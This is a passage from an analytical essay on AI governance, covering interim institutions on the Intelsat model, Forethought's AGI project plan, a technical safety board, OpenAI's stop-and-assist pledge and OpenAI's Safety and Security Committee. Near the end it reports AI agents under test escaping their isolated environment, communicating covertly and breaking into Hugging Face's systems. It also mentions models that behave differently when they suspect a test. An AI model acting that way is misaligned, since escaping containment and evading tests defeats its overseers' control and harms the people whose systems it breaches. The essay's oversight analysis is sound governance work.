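| Bargaining power | Moved towards the other members | Stayed with five powers, each with a veto and its own army | Permanent members kept their veto over amendments |
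| Default | Interim terms continue | States volunteer forces | The Charter stays as it is |
| Result | In force three years late | No agreement | No conference |

In all three cases, the default suited the strongest states, so it cannot explain why only Intelsat's members set up the institution they had postponed. Intelsat's deadlines explain part of the difference, since a named government had to take specific steps by specific dates. Bargaining power probably mattered more. A deadline in Article 43 would have embarrassed the five powers in 1946 or 1947, but it would not have made the US and the Soviet Union trust each other with a joint army. Intelsat's members were mostly on good terms and had a shared interest in connecting telephone calls.

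### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) borrows heavily from this history. Under the plan, a group of governments would pay one or more companies to build AGI and would ban the largest training runs anywhere else. The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of the benefits can come from giving the other countries influence over a few decisions while the US runs the project day to day.

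The US would hold 52% of the shares, and the eight other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that keep the project's rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the US could decide ordinary questions alone. It would take two-thirds of the votes to make major decisions, including the choice of company, limits on the values that developers build into the AI, when to deploy a model, and changes to the treaty.

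If every share carried a vote, the US would need another 14.7 percentage points for a major decision, which is nearly everything the other founders hold. But companies may buy shares without receiving votes. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52% would amount to 67.5% of those, giving the US a two-thirds majority by itself.

The plan would restore the check by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty in its appendix omits this condition. Intelsat's formula was more reliable because it required a fixed number of votes beyond those of the largest member. The US therefore always needed partners, however the other shares changed.

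The draft treaty is explicitly interim. Members would make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. An expert committee would settle any dispute about whether AGI had arrived, but the draft does not specify who would appoint the committee. Such disputes could be contentious because the plan counts an AI as AGI only if it does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. A very powerful system might fall short of that for years, and the five-year period would not begin until one met the definition.

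Intelsat's treaty named who would write the report and who would call the conference. The AGI draft names neither and has no provision for what happens if the date passes. These gaps are easy to fill, and Forethought presents the plan as unfinished, with details that are almost certainly wrong. Forethought does not currently intend to develop it further.

### A board for technical safety only

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone, without taking a position on whether one should exist. It proposes a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The board would decide whether the project may train a model with more computing power than before, and whether staff may use a finished model for particular kinds of research.

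The project's engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument for safety, before and after the main stage of training, before internal use, and whenever a model gains access to more systems or data. OpenAI has also proposed safety cases for training runs. Passing each checkpoint would take a supermajority, so a minority of the board could block the project. If a supermajority meant two-thirds, two votes against would be enough on a board of five.

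Such a board would be very powerful, so Hastings-Woodhouse would limit it to judging whether training or using a model is technically safe. Other officials would make strategic decisions about the model, including whether to negotiate with a rival country after a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there is no "bright line" between technical and strategic questions and asks only for as much separation as possible. For a model that forecasts world events, for example, the board could test how often the model misleads its users, but not how an adversary would react on learning that American leaders rely on it.

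The difficulty extends beyond unusual applications, because the board would also set the level of acceptable risk. Suppose testers estimate a 1 in 500 chance that people will lose control of a new model, and intelligence officers expect a rival to build its equal within four months. A board with a limit of 1 in 1,000 would refuse permission, but if its members had worried more about the rival and set the limit at 1 in 200, it would approve. A strategic judgement about the rival would therefore decide the vote, since the test results are the same in both cases.

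Congress could set the limit in advance and leave the board to apply it. Elected politicians would then make the strategic judgement, and they are better placed to answer for it. The problem would remain, however, because, as Hastings-Woodhouse also observes, nobody has an established method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. A board member who fears the rival can accept the lower of the testers' estimates.

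Safety is easiest to separate from strategy on narrow factual questions, such as whether a model broke out of its test environment. On other questions, much depends on who is allowed to label a question strategic, because that person can take it away from the board. The Larkfield product team did much the same when it registered a new model as an update.

The two proposals also require approval at different stages. Forethought's list of major decisions includes deployment but not the start of a larger training run, although members would have to agree, by a two-thirds majority, on a general policy for managing risk as models grow. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would vote on whether to start the run, which avoids the weakness of checking models only at release.

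### When the second negotiation may come too late

Interim powers can become permanent if their holder grows stronger in the meantime. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought concedes that the US might be less willing to trade away later influence over AI if it expected its dominance to grow. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how such dominance might grow. The first project to build AGI could use it to develop far more capable systems, quickly enough to overpower every other country, and would then decide whether to give any power back.

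The same essay recommends an interim arrangement that defers the final design, because people will make fewer mistakes in designing institutions after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. But if AI progress is as fast and concentrated as the essay warns, by the time the other members know best what to ask for, they will no longer be able to insist on it.

The negotiations could also take too long. Intelsat's second negotiation took four years from the opening of the conference to the agreement's entry into force. If AGI talks began on the day experts declared that AGI existed and went at the same pace, the new terms would meet the five-year deadline but might still come too late to affect the decisions that mattered. Intelsat could tolerate the delay because the interim committee kept the satellites working and the new agreement mainly changed who ran them.

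Forethought's partial answer is to give the other founders some physical control over the project. Half of its computing power would be outside the US, and every founding government could shut down the data centres with a kill switch. If the technology allows it, each founder would also keep an encrypted part of the model, and nobody could run the full model without the consent of six of the nine. These controls could preserve the other founders' bargaining power for longer than votes would, but only until somebody obtains a complete copy of the model or trains a comparable one elsewhere.

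The American position also has a weakness it did not have in 1964. The US could build satellites without its allies, but advanced chips depend on TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, and on machines from ASML, a company in the Netherlands. Allies therefore have more bargaining power at the start. They could use it to get a better default, such as a clause that cuts the American vote to 40% if no definitive agreement is in force by a fixed date. They could also schedule the second talks for a set date, so that the talks could start before anyone has to agree that AGI exists. A sufficiently powerful government could ignore both clauses, so they would have to take effect while it still needed its partners.

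The difficulty of reaching decisions and the harm from mistaken ones still favour an interim agreement over a permanent one drafted now. The objections mostly concern how long the interim agreement should last and what the weaker members hold in the meantime.

### The Manchester Compact

The British government has begun with principles and left the institutions for later. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) puts one principle above the rest, that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and adds four "guardrails":

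- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail comes closest to creating an oversight body, but it leaves open who appoints the experts, what they may see and what happens if they object. Burnham has delegated part of the next step to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, which is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The task is hard, and the institute itself has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on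 more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. Common standards would spare developers from conflicting national rules. But waiting for them means that slow international talks could delay the British law, and the announcement sets no date after which Britain would legislate alone.

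Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the US and China. Britain has less to offer them than the US offered its partners in 1964. It has made its AI institute's expertise available to other countries, but it does not control a technology they cannot get elsewhere.

The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September, opens with AI's promise for productivity, competitiveness and science. That week, all the G20 members backed an American-led preference for using existing regulators over creating new ones for AI, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), though they still differed widely on oversight and safety. A government that holds to this position could agree to independent checks in Manchester and still refuse to create a body to carry them out.

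## OpenAI's promise to stop competing, which was never specified

A company can also make a promise and leave its terms to be negotiated later. In April 2018, OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory, published its Charter, a short statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" was close to reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would give up competing and help that project instead. This is usually called the stop-and-assist pledge.

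OpenAI's stated reason was a fear that the last stage of AGI development would become a race, with too little time for safety precautions. If one leading competitor dropped out and helped the other, neither would need to rush. The pledge also fits OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to the Charter, OpenAI would consider that mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it. Although OpenAI promised to step aside if another developer was about to reach AGI first, it also committed in the Charter to staying at the cutting edge of AI, arguing that advocacy alone would not be enough.

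The Charter covers the details in one sentence, which says that OpenAI would work them out in "case-by-case agreements" and that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This postponed the details without saying who would negotiate or approve the agreements. An agreement also needs two parties, so the project that OpenAI wanted to help could refuse.

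### What the wording leaves open

| Question | What the Charter settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which situations does it cover? | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project close to building AGI first | Whose values count, whether a government project qualifies, and which of two qualifying rivals to help |
| Who decides? | Nothing | Who vets the rival, who estimates its chances, and who prevails if the board disagrees with management or is itself split |
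| What information do they receive? | Nothing | How OpenAI would learn what a secretive rival has built |
| What happens if nobody acts? | Nothing | Whether anyone has to raise the question; until someone does, OpenAI goes on competing |
| Who may change the arrangement? | Nothing | Whether OpenAI may withdraw the pledge, and by what vote |

The word "assist" is just as vague. In *AI & Antitrust*, a legal analysis of the pledge, Hua and Belfield (2021) distinguish helping the leader directly, for instance through a joint venture or merger, from slowing one's own work by dismissing staff or moving them to safety research. OpenAI could lend a rival 20 engineers or hand over its data centres, and call either assistance.

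The promise to stop competing has become far more expensive to keep. When OpenAI was a research laboratory, stopping mostly meant ending a line of research, but the company now has a large business to lose. The nonprofit that controls it holds a stake worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who monitor OpenAI's restructuring. The people best placed to insist on the pledge would therefore lose much of their own organisation's wealth if OpenAI kept it.

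### Two forecasters, 40% and 60%

Suppose everyone at OpenAI agrees that a hypothetical rival, Northgate, is value-aligned and careful about safety. One forecaster puts Northgate's chance of building AGI within two years at 40%, and another puts it at 60%. OpenAI would keep competing if it used the first forecast, but should start negotiating if it used the second. It would also keep competing if it used the average, because 50% is not better than even. A third forecast of 52% would move the median to 52% and trigger the pledge. The Charter contains no rule for choosing among these methods, and no one has the job of choosing.

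Agreeing on the forecaster would not be enough, because "success" could mean building AGI or building safe AGI. If OpenAI accepts the 60%, and the same forecaster gives Northgate's AGI, if it arrives, an 80% chance of being safe, then the chance that Northgate builds a safe AGI is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, just below the trigger.

The pledge also applies only to a project that gets close "before we do". If the forecaster gives OpenAI a 65% chance over the same two years, management can argue that Northgate isn't ahead. In a tight race, staff at each laboratory might sincerely believe that the other isn't ahead, since they know their own unreleased models much better than their rival's.

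OpenAI could wait until both forecasters agree, but if each estimate rises by five points a quarter, the lower one passes 50% only after nine months, when it reaches 55%. Negotiations would begin with 15 months left of the original two years. Even then, a reluctant board could say that the Charter describes only what a typical trigger "might be", and that Northgate is not a typical case.

### The pledge after 2018

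Microsoft's investment in OpenAI threatened the pledge within about a year. During the 2019 negotiations, Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, gave chief executive Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands. Keeping the pledge was at the top, according to a New Yorker article quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud. Amodei recalled, "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

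Tech Brew reports that the story draws on the notes of Amodei, who now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors. If the account is right, Microsoft, an investor, gained a veto over mergers, the fullest form of assistance, while the text of the Charter stayed the same. That veto would not by itself have stopped OpenAI from lending researchers or slowing its own work.

OpenAI continued to cite the pledge in public. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the pledge and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, which compares OpenAI's successive plans, concludes that the December 2024 proposal would have ended the pledge by default.

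The promise survived because two state attorneys general took an interest in the Charter. Paragraph 4 of the California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI, dated 27 October 2025, requires the new public benefit corporation (PBC) to publish the Charter, which the agreement describes as setting out "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". It is less clear whether the company must also carry out each principle, although the words "will use" would support California if it argued that the company must.

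Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, welcomed the paragraph on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI*. He recalled that someone in the Delaware attorney general's office had told the press it was an important concession. The episode's summary goes further and calls the pledge "binding". But Whitmer would have preferred parts of the Charter to be in the company's certificate of incorporation, which is harder to change, and they are not there.

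The agreement does little to protect the Charter from changes. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before changing its mission, but not before changing the Charter. Paragraph 4 also identifies the Charter by its web address, so whether an edited page would still comply could be disputed, and a court in San Francisco would hear that dispute. If California sued over the pledge itself, the judges would have to decide for themselves whether the rival was value-aligned and whose forecast to believe.

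On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a second set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The pledge is not among them, and the document does not mention the Charter. The closest passage is under resilience, where Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments, international bodies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

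This is broader than the pledge in one respect, since it could apply when no rival is ahead. It is also weaker, because OpenAI now only expects to collaborate, whereas it had committed to stepping aside, and the rough trigger of better-than-even odds within two years is gone. Altman promises openness about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but does not explain why the pledge is missing from the new list. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

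However, the older Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026 with the pledge intact, according to Not For Private Gain, which adds that the company had given little public indication of how it viewed the obligation. OpenAI's public policy agenda, published in June, named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work (OpenAI, 2026). The company therefore publishes two lists of principles, with no public rule on which prevails. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to state in its first annual report on the mission whether it remains committed to the pledge and what it has done to prepare.

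On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a plan in which laboratories would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. All the companies would slow down together, so none would have to stop competing. OpenAI also argues in the proposal that commercial competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. That is a serious objection to its pledge to stop competing, because a company that puts its resources behind the leader makes the leader stronger.

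### Whether competition law would allow it

Hua and Belfield examined the pledge under Article 101 of the EU's main treaty, which prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition. Companies that violate it can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, and it can apply to American companies with customers in the EU.

A promise that a company makes on its own falls outside the prohibition, but an agreement between competitors may break it as soon as they reach it, even if they never carry it out. The legal risk therefore grows when OpenAI makes the "case-by-case agreements" that its Charter calls for. It could arise earlier if other laboratories published similar pledges and regulators treated the announcements as a common understanding. Hua and Belfield advise OpenAI not to urge competitors to adopt the pledge, but such a pledge does more good if all the leading competitors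 make it.

Article 101 would probably not apply if OpenAI unilaterally moved its researchers to safety work. If it instead joined the leader's research, the two might qualify for an exemption for joint research and development. To qualify under the rules in force in 2021, companies improving an existing technology could hold no more than 25% of the market between them, and a leading AI developer and OpenAI might well exceed that. For a wholly new product, the exemption lasted through the research and for seven years after the first sale, but only if effective competition in innovation remained. Companies that failed these tests could still try to show that the benefits outweighed the harm to competition.

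To reduce the risk, Hua and Belfield recommend cooperating as early as possible and redirecting the assisting company's AI work towards safety instead of shutting it down. The Charter's typical trigger is poorly suited to early cooperation, because it comes when AGI may be only two years away. American law creates similar doubts. Lawfare reports that AI laboratories fear scrutiny from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission if they cooperate on safety, and that Anthropic has asked for clearer rules.

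### Sensible delay or empty promise

There is a good case that OpenAI was right to wait. In 2018 nobody could know which rival would come close, whether it would be a company or a government, or what help it would need. A detailed plan might have been useless by the time anyone needed it, and agreements signed in advance could have broken competition law. A precise trigger might also have tempted a rival to exaggerate its progress to remove OpenAI as a competitor.

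On this view the pledge was a statement of intent, and such statements can matter. It gave Amodei something to hold Altman to in 2019 and the attorneys general a text to preserve in 2025. It also helps show what the mission means, and the mission does bind OpenAI's directors. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If that is what the mission means, directors who may consider only the mission on safety issues might have to help a safer rival even without the pledge.

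These arguments justify leaving the form of assistance open, but they don't explain why OpenAI didn't name who would decide or set a date for raising the question. It could have done both without knowing anything about the future rival. In 2018, OpenAI could have written that three outside forecasters would publish their estimates every January. If the median was above 50%, the board would have to vote within 60 days and give written reasons, and no larger training run could start before the vote. The board could still have refused to help Northgate, but it would have had to do so openly.

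Without such a procedure, OpenAI can let the moment to act pass without anyone deciding to break the promise, much as some parliaments never passed the laws that their constitutions called for. The pledge is therefore too weak to bind the company in practice, even if a court finds some legal force in paragraph 4. The moment to act on it may be close. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, a rival a few months behind would already be well inside the Charter's two-year window.

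## The committee that can halt OpenAI's releases

OpenAI never worked out how it would stop competing, but it has been much more specific about another of its principles, that its mission outranks profit in matters of safety. The Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors who can stop a model's release, is now mainly responsible for applying that principle. The committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, and oversees the business, OpenAI Group PBC ("the company").

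### The board crisis of November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI had no committee that could halt its releases. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole business and could dismiss its chief executive by a vote. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. According to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), employees revolted, investors put the board under heavy pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

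An independent review later found that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because of safety concerns. The crisis therefore showed that the board could not enforce its decision, but not whether OpenAI would put safety before profit. The directors had the legal power they needed, but they could not force the engineers to keep working or the investors to keep funding the business.

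Dismissing the chief executive is a clumsy way to deal with a dangerous model. It puts every employee's job and every investor's stake in doubt, so they all have a reason to resist. Holding back one model for a month harms them far less, so a board may find that narrower power easier to use.

### A committee with unpublished powers

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, just after Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" for the sake of "shiny products". The committee's first task, according to Fortune (2024), was to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards over 90 days and then send recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he would help judge his own company's work. Senior employees, including the head of security and the chief scientist, were also members.

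In September 2024, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who sits on OpenAI's board, became the committee's chair, and Altman left the committee. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment on his departure, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

On 15 September the directors set out the committee's powers in a Unanimous Written Consent, a resolution passed without a meeting. OpenAI has not published it. The resolution's best-known phrase, which the California Attorney General later quoted in the state's agreement with OpenAI, puts the committee in charge of "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" in the development and deployment of models.

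People were now assigned to apply the principle, and the chief executive was no longer one of them. But the committee's powers came from a board resolution, which a board can normally replace with another, as Larkfield's board did to bypass its committee.

### Why OpenAI had to negotiate

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and paid for charitable work in health care, education and science.

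Two state attorneys general could obstruct the plan. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets in his state. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. In a letter quoted by MLex, the two attorneys general told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and that their offices would enforce this. Former employees and academics wrote to them opposing the plan.

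OpenAI also had to complete the restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment round led by SoftBank, Fortune reported. Delay therefore threatened the company that would have to accept the limits, which helps explain why two state officials obtained so much from it. For Intelsat's members, by contrast, delay had left the strongest government's majority in place.

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and negotiations over the terms continued until October. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with what came before:

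| | Structure until October 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No; at best, directors would balance the two | Yes on safety and security, otherwise no |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Safety and security decisions, and the appointment of the company's directors |
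| What can the attorneys general supervise? | The nonprofit's control of the business | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's remaining powers and OpenAI's promises to them |

Until 2025 the principle applied to every decision, but the directors had few ways to enforce it short of dismissing people. It is now more precise and applies to only one class of decisions. A committee is responsible for those decisions, and an outside official can go to court over them.

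### What the California agreement requires

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed their agreement on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a statement with mostly the same terms the next day. Paragraphs 8 to 11 contain the core of the arrangement.

Under paragraph 8, directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, not the stockholders' financial interests or "any other interest". This rule covers every decision the committee's members make in that role and the company board's own decisions on the same matters.

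Suppose a delay would cost the company $400 million. A director can vote for the delay on safety grounds without breaching any duty to the stockholders, but voting against it to save the money would violate the certificate. That motive is hard to prove, because a director can always say that an early release serves humanity. Not For Private Gain therefore proposed that the attorneys general require written records, made at the time, of how the committee reached its important decisions.

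Paragraph 9 makes the committee part of the nonprofit, so the company's shareholders have no vote on who sits on the nonprofit's board or, therefore, on the committee. They can remove the company's own directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares after the restructuring, so if it voted to keep a director, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares to remove that director.

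A nonprofit's committee has no automatic authority inside a separate corporation, so the paragraph requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with the practice before the restructuring. OpenAI must promptly give the attorney general the contract and any important amendment to it.

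**Paragraph 10** requires the chair to be a director of the nonprofit and not of the company. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever that board regularly receives, plus anything else it learns about the safety and security of AI. If executives don't tell the company's directors about a problem, the paragraph gives him no right to hear of it either.

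Paragraph 11 lets the committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the applicable risk thresholds in the Preparedness Framework would permit release. For example, if a model stayed below every threshold for cyberattacks and biological weapons but behaved differently whenever it suspected a test, the committee could halt its release even if management pointed out that the model had passed.

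The remaining paragraphs concern the committee's resources and independence, and what outsiders learn.

| Paragraph | What it requires | What it does not fix |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The company gives the nonprofit the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge; if they disagree, the nonprofit's board decides | A minimum budget or number of staff |
| 14 | Within a year, at least one more nonprofit director besides the committee's chair stays off the company's board | A majority of such directors |
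| 17 | The company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | What the report must contain, beyond showing progress |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special stock, or a headquarters outside California | A notice period for changes to the committee's powers |

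The notice period gives the attorney general three weeks to study a change, question OpenAI or go to court, but no power to veto the change. The period begins only once OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

The committee itself has less protection. The nonprofit must give "advance notice" of important changes to the committee's authority, but that notice could be as short as an afternoon. Changes to the contract need only reach the attorney general promptly, which may be after they take effect. But neither side can end the agreement alone, and in it OpenAI states that the committee will keep its power to halt releases. OpenAI can't lawfully abolish that power by a board vote, as Larkfield did, but it has more freedom to change the procedure for using it.

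### What "safety and security" covers

Neither attorney general's published terms define "safety and security". Not For Private Gain's September 2026 update points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it understands the phrase. A model that can break into banks plainly raises a security issue, but a contract with the Pentagon, lobbying against a safety law, or a decision to double the size of a training run is harder to classify. The classification matters because, on issues outside "safety and security", the company's directors may again weigh revenue and the committee has no right of approval.

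Paragraph 8 partly answers this question, since it treats all the committee's official decisions as safety and security matters. The committee could perhaps expand its authority by taking up a new question. But the company could argue that the contract gives the committee no say on that question, and outsiders can't judge the dispute because OpenAI has not published the contract.

The phrase "effective approval right" could also mean either that every release needs the committee's consent or that a release goes ahead unless the committee objects. Larkfield's committee got opposite results under those two rules when one member was in hospital. Stokel-Walker notes that under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. That fits the second reading better, although Kolter has spoken of a "final review" by the committee.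 The reference to earlier practice doesn't clarify the phrase, because OpenAI hasn't published a full account of that practice either.

It is also unclear how early the committee can act. The written consent covers the development of models as well as their deployment, but the strongest measure paragraph 11 names is halting a release. The committee can act before a model reaches any customer only if "mitigation measures" include pausing a training run or an internal test.

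OpenAI may have good reasons to keep parts of the contract private. For example, disclosing security procedures could help an attacker. The attorney general, who would enforce the contract, is entitled to a copy, but employees and the public still can't tell when OpenAI is breaking its terms.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company. Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that management had not pushed back.

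Kolter's sworn testimony describes a committee that asks questions and sometimes slows the company down. It gives little evidence of how much resistance the committee could overcome. Not For Private Gain found no public details of when or why the committee had used its authority. His words would fit either a two-week delay that management half wanted or a three-month delay to the company's most important product. The lack of pushback may mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

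### Who sits on both boards

When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who didn't also sit on the company's board. The others had to serve the mission as nonprofit directors and, except on safety matters, balance it against the stockholders' interests as company directors. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the company's growth, because it holds a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and could influence the committee's decisions on releases.

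On 9 September 2026, some weeks before the deadline in paragraph 14, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Until 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he brings a "technically grounded perspective" and is prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will now stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

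The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, reports that two of the 11 directors sit only on the nonprofit's board. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but did not fulfill its purpose. The two would need votes from four of the other nine directors to win a vote of the full board.

OpenAI had named four committee members by October 2025, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. If those four have stayed, Christiano is the fifth, and he and Kolter need only one more vote for a majority. His appointment therefore changed the committee more than the board, although the board still decides who sits on it.

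### Staff and the first mission report

Part-time directors can't examine a frontier model themselves. They need people to read test results, question engineers and notice what a report omits. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to do this. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, to run its grants and operations, and by September it still had no chief executive.

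Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This is a reasonable account of who does the daily work, since safety research needs the company's models and computers, but it is an odd way to describe a nonprofit whose main power over the company concerns safety.

The committee may rely on the company's employees, since paragraph 13 entitles the nonprofit to use them. But these employees work for the managers whose decisions the committee reviews, and they may hesitate to write a damaging report. The same paragraph lets the nonprofit's board insist on more help and settle any disagreement itself. So if the committee lacks staff, a lack of legal power is unlikely to be the cause. The directors have either not asked for staff or not told the public about them.

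The annual report on the mission could clear up much of this. OpenAI had not published the first one by September 2026, a month before the anniversary of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to explain when the committee had used its powers, what staff and money it had, and how it learned of safety incidents. Paragraph 17 requires none of these details, so the report could show progress towards the mission by describing grants and new products without mentioning the committee.

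### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

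The agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, so a veto over releases alone could not have prevented the attack. Staff had several earlier chances to act, which Not For Private Gain pieced together mostly from what OpenAI disclosed afterwards:

- In May a team noticed that agents meant to work separately were communicating, but did not grasp what it meant.
- On 27 June the employees handling suspicious activity traced it to a test and advised that stopping the test "was not required".
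- On 7 July OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations, three days after agents had crashed an internal server.
- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. It had taken about a week to realise this, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Deciding whether to continue a test after a warning looks like a safety and security decision in any ordinary sense. If so, the directors were allowed to consider only the mission when overseeing it, and it fell within the practices the committee reviews. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

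The committee may have remained uninformed for either of two reasons. Staff may have recognised a serious problem and not passed it on. A reporting rule would help with that, such as one requiring a call to the chair within 24 hours whenever an agent leaves its test environment. Or staff may not have recognised the problem, in which case the remedy is better monitoring. The second explanation appears to fit much of the record, since the team in May missed the significance of what it saw and OpenAI's monitors of the models' reasoning did not run on the tests involved. Paragraph 10 solves neither problem, because it gives the chair only what has already reached the company's board.

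Not For Private Gain calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable, but the warnings are easier to connect in hindsight than they were for engineers watching many experiments at once. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI's form of governance. OpenAI has since isolated its test environments further, tightened limits on internet access and added monitoring. It also assigned the committee to oversee the investigation and asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently.

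### Three dismissals

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

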